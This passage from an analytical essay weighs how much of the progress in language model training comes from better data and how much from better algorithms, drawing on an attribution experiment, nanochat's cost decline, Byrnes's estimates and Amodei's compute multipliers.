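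The separate gains in compute also match the joint gain less closely than the scores do. Multiplying 12.0x by 3.7x gives 44x, about three times the joint gain. Data and recipes may partly replace each other, or the separate figures may count a shared benefit twice, as removal credits do. The mismatch could also come from noise or from the shape of the curves, since gaining a point can take more compute at some scores than at others.

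A Shapley division of the 15x gain attributes about 7.0x to data and about 2.2x to recipes. Data's share of the logarithmic gain is 72%, compared with 66% if the separate figures are multiplied. The division is the same whether the separate figures measure the effect of adding one improvement to the 2019 combination or removing one from the 2025 combination, as long as both were measured the same way.

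The experiment did not test how techniques within a recipe interact, because the researchers always swapped whole recipes. Gundlach's finding that the parts of a modern Transformer depend on one another could be true even if data and recipes were completely independent.

### Larger models and other kinds of data

The two researchers warn against dismissing model research, which they think mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Large training runs can become unstable or very slow, or run out of memory, and much of the work on normalisation, mixture of experts and FlashAttention deals with these problems. A technique that prevents a large model from failing gives almost no benefit to a small one that already trains without trouble.

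They also expect data quality to matter less in large models. Junk in the training text crowds out useful information in a small model, which has little capacity, but a large model can absorb more of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer who then repeats that text dozens of times may do worse than one who uses a larger, messier collection.

But the benefit of more data could grow with scale. By Chinchilla's rule, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. Above about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the dataset would run out and the developer would have to repeat text. The experiment therefore mostly measured the quality of the data, and its largest run used about 1,300 times less compute than the 2023 budget in Gundlach's study. Nobody has shown whether data's lead over recipes grows or shrinks between those scales.

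The researchers also left out machine-written data, text written by paid experts, and reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the past two years. Most of their datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The gains from better selection within a fixed archive must eventually stop, so the yearly gain of 1.51x is a poor guide to the future unless developers find new sources.

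### Do breakthroughs follow new datasets?

A bolder argument appears in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a reprint of an essay first published on Substack in 2025. It claims that the basic methods behind four celebrated breakthroughs existed by the 1990s and that each breakthrough opened up a new source of data:

| Breakthrough | Source of data |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet |
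| The Transformer | Text from the whole web |
| RLHF | People's judgements of answers |
| Reasoning models | Programs that check answers |

On this account, other methods would probably have worked as well. Without AlexNet, another network could have learned from ImageNet, and without the Transformer, developers might have made do with LSTMs. The essay's main evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network in hundreds of ways, until it roughly matched a Transformer trained on the same data.

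James Betker, writing after almost a year at OpenAI, went further and concluded that a model's behaviour depends on its dataset and "nothing else". He had trained many generative models and found that nearly all those trained on the same dataset ended up behaving alike, given enough parameters and training time.

These observations are compatible with large gains from better recipes. Two networks can reach the same performance with very different amounts of training compute, and a compute-equivalent gain measures that difference. Betker himself describes everything except the dataset as a means of delivering compute efficiently. Efficiency affects which models a developer can afford to train. In Gundlach's experiments, an LSTM needed many times as much compute as a Transformer to learn equally well from the same text.

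The timing also fits poorly with the dataset theory. ImageNet contests had run for two years before AlexNet won. The web was full of text long before 2017, and compilers could check programs decades before o1. Each breakthrough came when somebody found a way to learn from the data at scale, which also required methods and computers. The essay Freethink reprinted partly acknowledges this when it describes the breakthroughs as having "unlocked" their data.

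The essay is more persuasive about substitutes. Many groups were working on network designs, so another usable design might have come along fairly soon. A dataset like ImageNet took years of human labelling, and few researchers wanted to do that work. Losing the dataset could therefore have delayed the field longer than losing the network, but the essay does not estimate either delay.

### Dividing nanochat's 600x

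Karpathy's nanochat project gives a rough check on data's share at a slightly larger scale. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's AI chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the 600x might divide into factors. The last column converts these factors into shares on a logarithmic scale.

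| Source | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25% |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | 2.5x | 14% |
| Better data | 8x | 33% |

Only the hardware figure is based on an outside estimate, that computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, or 6.3x over seven years. Byrnes chose the other factors to be plausible and to multiply to 600, and he says he did not check them in detail. He gave data a large factor because GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, which is carefully selected educational text, and the tests measure reasoning and knowledge.

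His guesses of 8x for data and 5x for algorithms are fairly close to the 12.0x and 3.7x that the recipe-and-data experiment found seven months later. The agreement is encouraging but limited evidence, because both comparisons involve small models and tests that favour educational text. The optimization factor is also doubtful because, as one commenter pointed out, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on chips that are easier to use at full capacity than modern GPUs, which leaves less room for improvement.

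### Compute multipliers and double counting

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes progress as a stream of improvements inside companies. In his terms, a "compute multiplier" of 2x lets a developer get for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. He says every leading company regularly finds many small multipliers of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and, very occasionally, one of about 10x. He guesses that together they come to about 4x a year.

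In this picture, progress is strongly cumulative. A 4x gain takes nearly eight improvements of 1.2x each, and companies publish few of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each 1.2x improvement saves the field at most about a month.

Byrnes finds the rate hard to believe, since 4x a year for seven years would be over 16,000x. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but the connections between them cause delays, so only 40% of their capacity goes to useful work, down from 60%. Its engineers then restore the 60%. The company now does twice as much useful computing, but someone who credits 2x to the chips and 1.5x to the engineers would count a gain of 3x.

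Public figures support part of this argument. Large training runs stayed between 30% and 55% of peak speed from 2019 to 2025, according to a list compiled by a commenter. Engineers worked hard to keep the share in that range as the number of chips grew, but their work does not appear as a rising trend. A removal calculation would still give them a lot of credit, because the extra chips would have been less useful without their work.

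Other commenters thought Byrnes had misread Amodei. One pointed out that 4x was a guess about the current rate, not an average over seven years. Byrnes replied that he would be surprised if progress had sped up so much, given that easier improvements were available in 2020. Another commenter had assumed that compute multipliers included better data. Byrnes doubts this because Amodei mentions only model design, hardware and ways of running a model efficiently. If data does count, 4x becomes easier to believe, since data gave the larger gain in the recipe-and-data experiment.

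Amodei's wording also suggests that his 4x includes cheaper hardware, since he gives it after noting that an older estimate of 1.68x a year leaves hardware out. Removing 1.3x a year for hardware would leave about 3.1x for everything else. In nanochat's 600x, everything except hardware comes to 100x, or 1.9x a year, though nanochat is a tiny model and leading companies may have found more improvements. On this reading, Amodei's figure describes falling costs, and double counting occurs only when a forecaster multiplies it by growth in computing that already includes the cheaper hardware.

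The boundary between data and algorithms is also unclear. One commenter argued that machine-written training data should count as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. The commenter also noted that the problem sets behind reasoning models would have been useless before anyone knew how to train on them. The recipe-and-data experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it could not have detected this strong interaction between method and data.

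### Missing credit for data work

Lists of important advances tend to leave out the people who build datasets. Even the Freethink essay on datasets includes no dataset among its examples of recent research progress, which are FlashAttention, speculative decoding (a way to generate text faster), Muon and DeepSeek-R1. Gundlach's list of innovations also has no datasets, because the study held data fixed.

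In March 2026, the record on the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The only listed change was a switch to ClimbMix, a dataset of 400 billion tokens from the chip company NVIDIA. On a logarithmic scale, the switch produced about three-quarters of the improvement since the January entry of 3.04 hours. Part of the saving may have come from stopping closer to the target, since the new model scored slightly lower than the previous record holder. The contributors column lists Karpathy and one other user. The entry mentions NVIDIA only in its description and does not name the people who built ClimbMix.

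The column may simply record who changed the code, and it would treat the inventor of an imported optimizer the same way. But an optimizer usually has a paper that other researchers cite by name. Data work often consists of many small decisions about which pages to remove and how to mix the rest, and companies have good reasons to keep those decisions secret.

Crediting the dataset's paper instead would solve only part of the problem, because the builders of a filtered web dataset depend on the archive that collected the pages, on earlier filtering methods and on everyone who wrote the text. Switching to a dataset that cuts training time by 27% is a 1.37x gain. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that gain equals at most seven weeks of progress, and less if a similar dataset was about to appear.

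DeepMind's Gopher may be a larger example. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observed that Gopher matched the common-sense scores of two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, and found no technique in its paper that would explain this. Byrnes suggested that the reason could be the 2.1 terabytes of books in Gopher's training collection, about twenty times as much as the dataset behind the other two families contained. DeepMind could also have had better settings that it never published, and nobody has run an experiment to decide between the two explanations. If Byrnes is right, much of the credit for a tenfold gain belongs to the people who obtained, scanned and cleaned those books.
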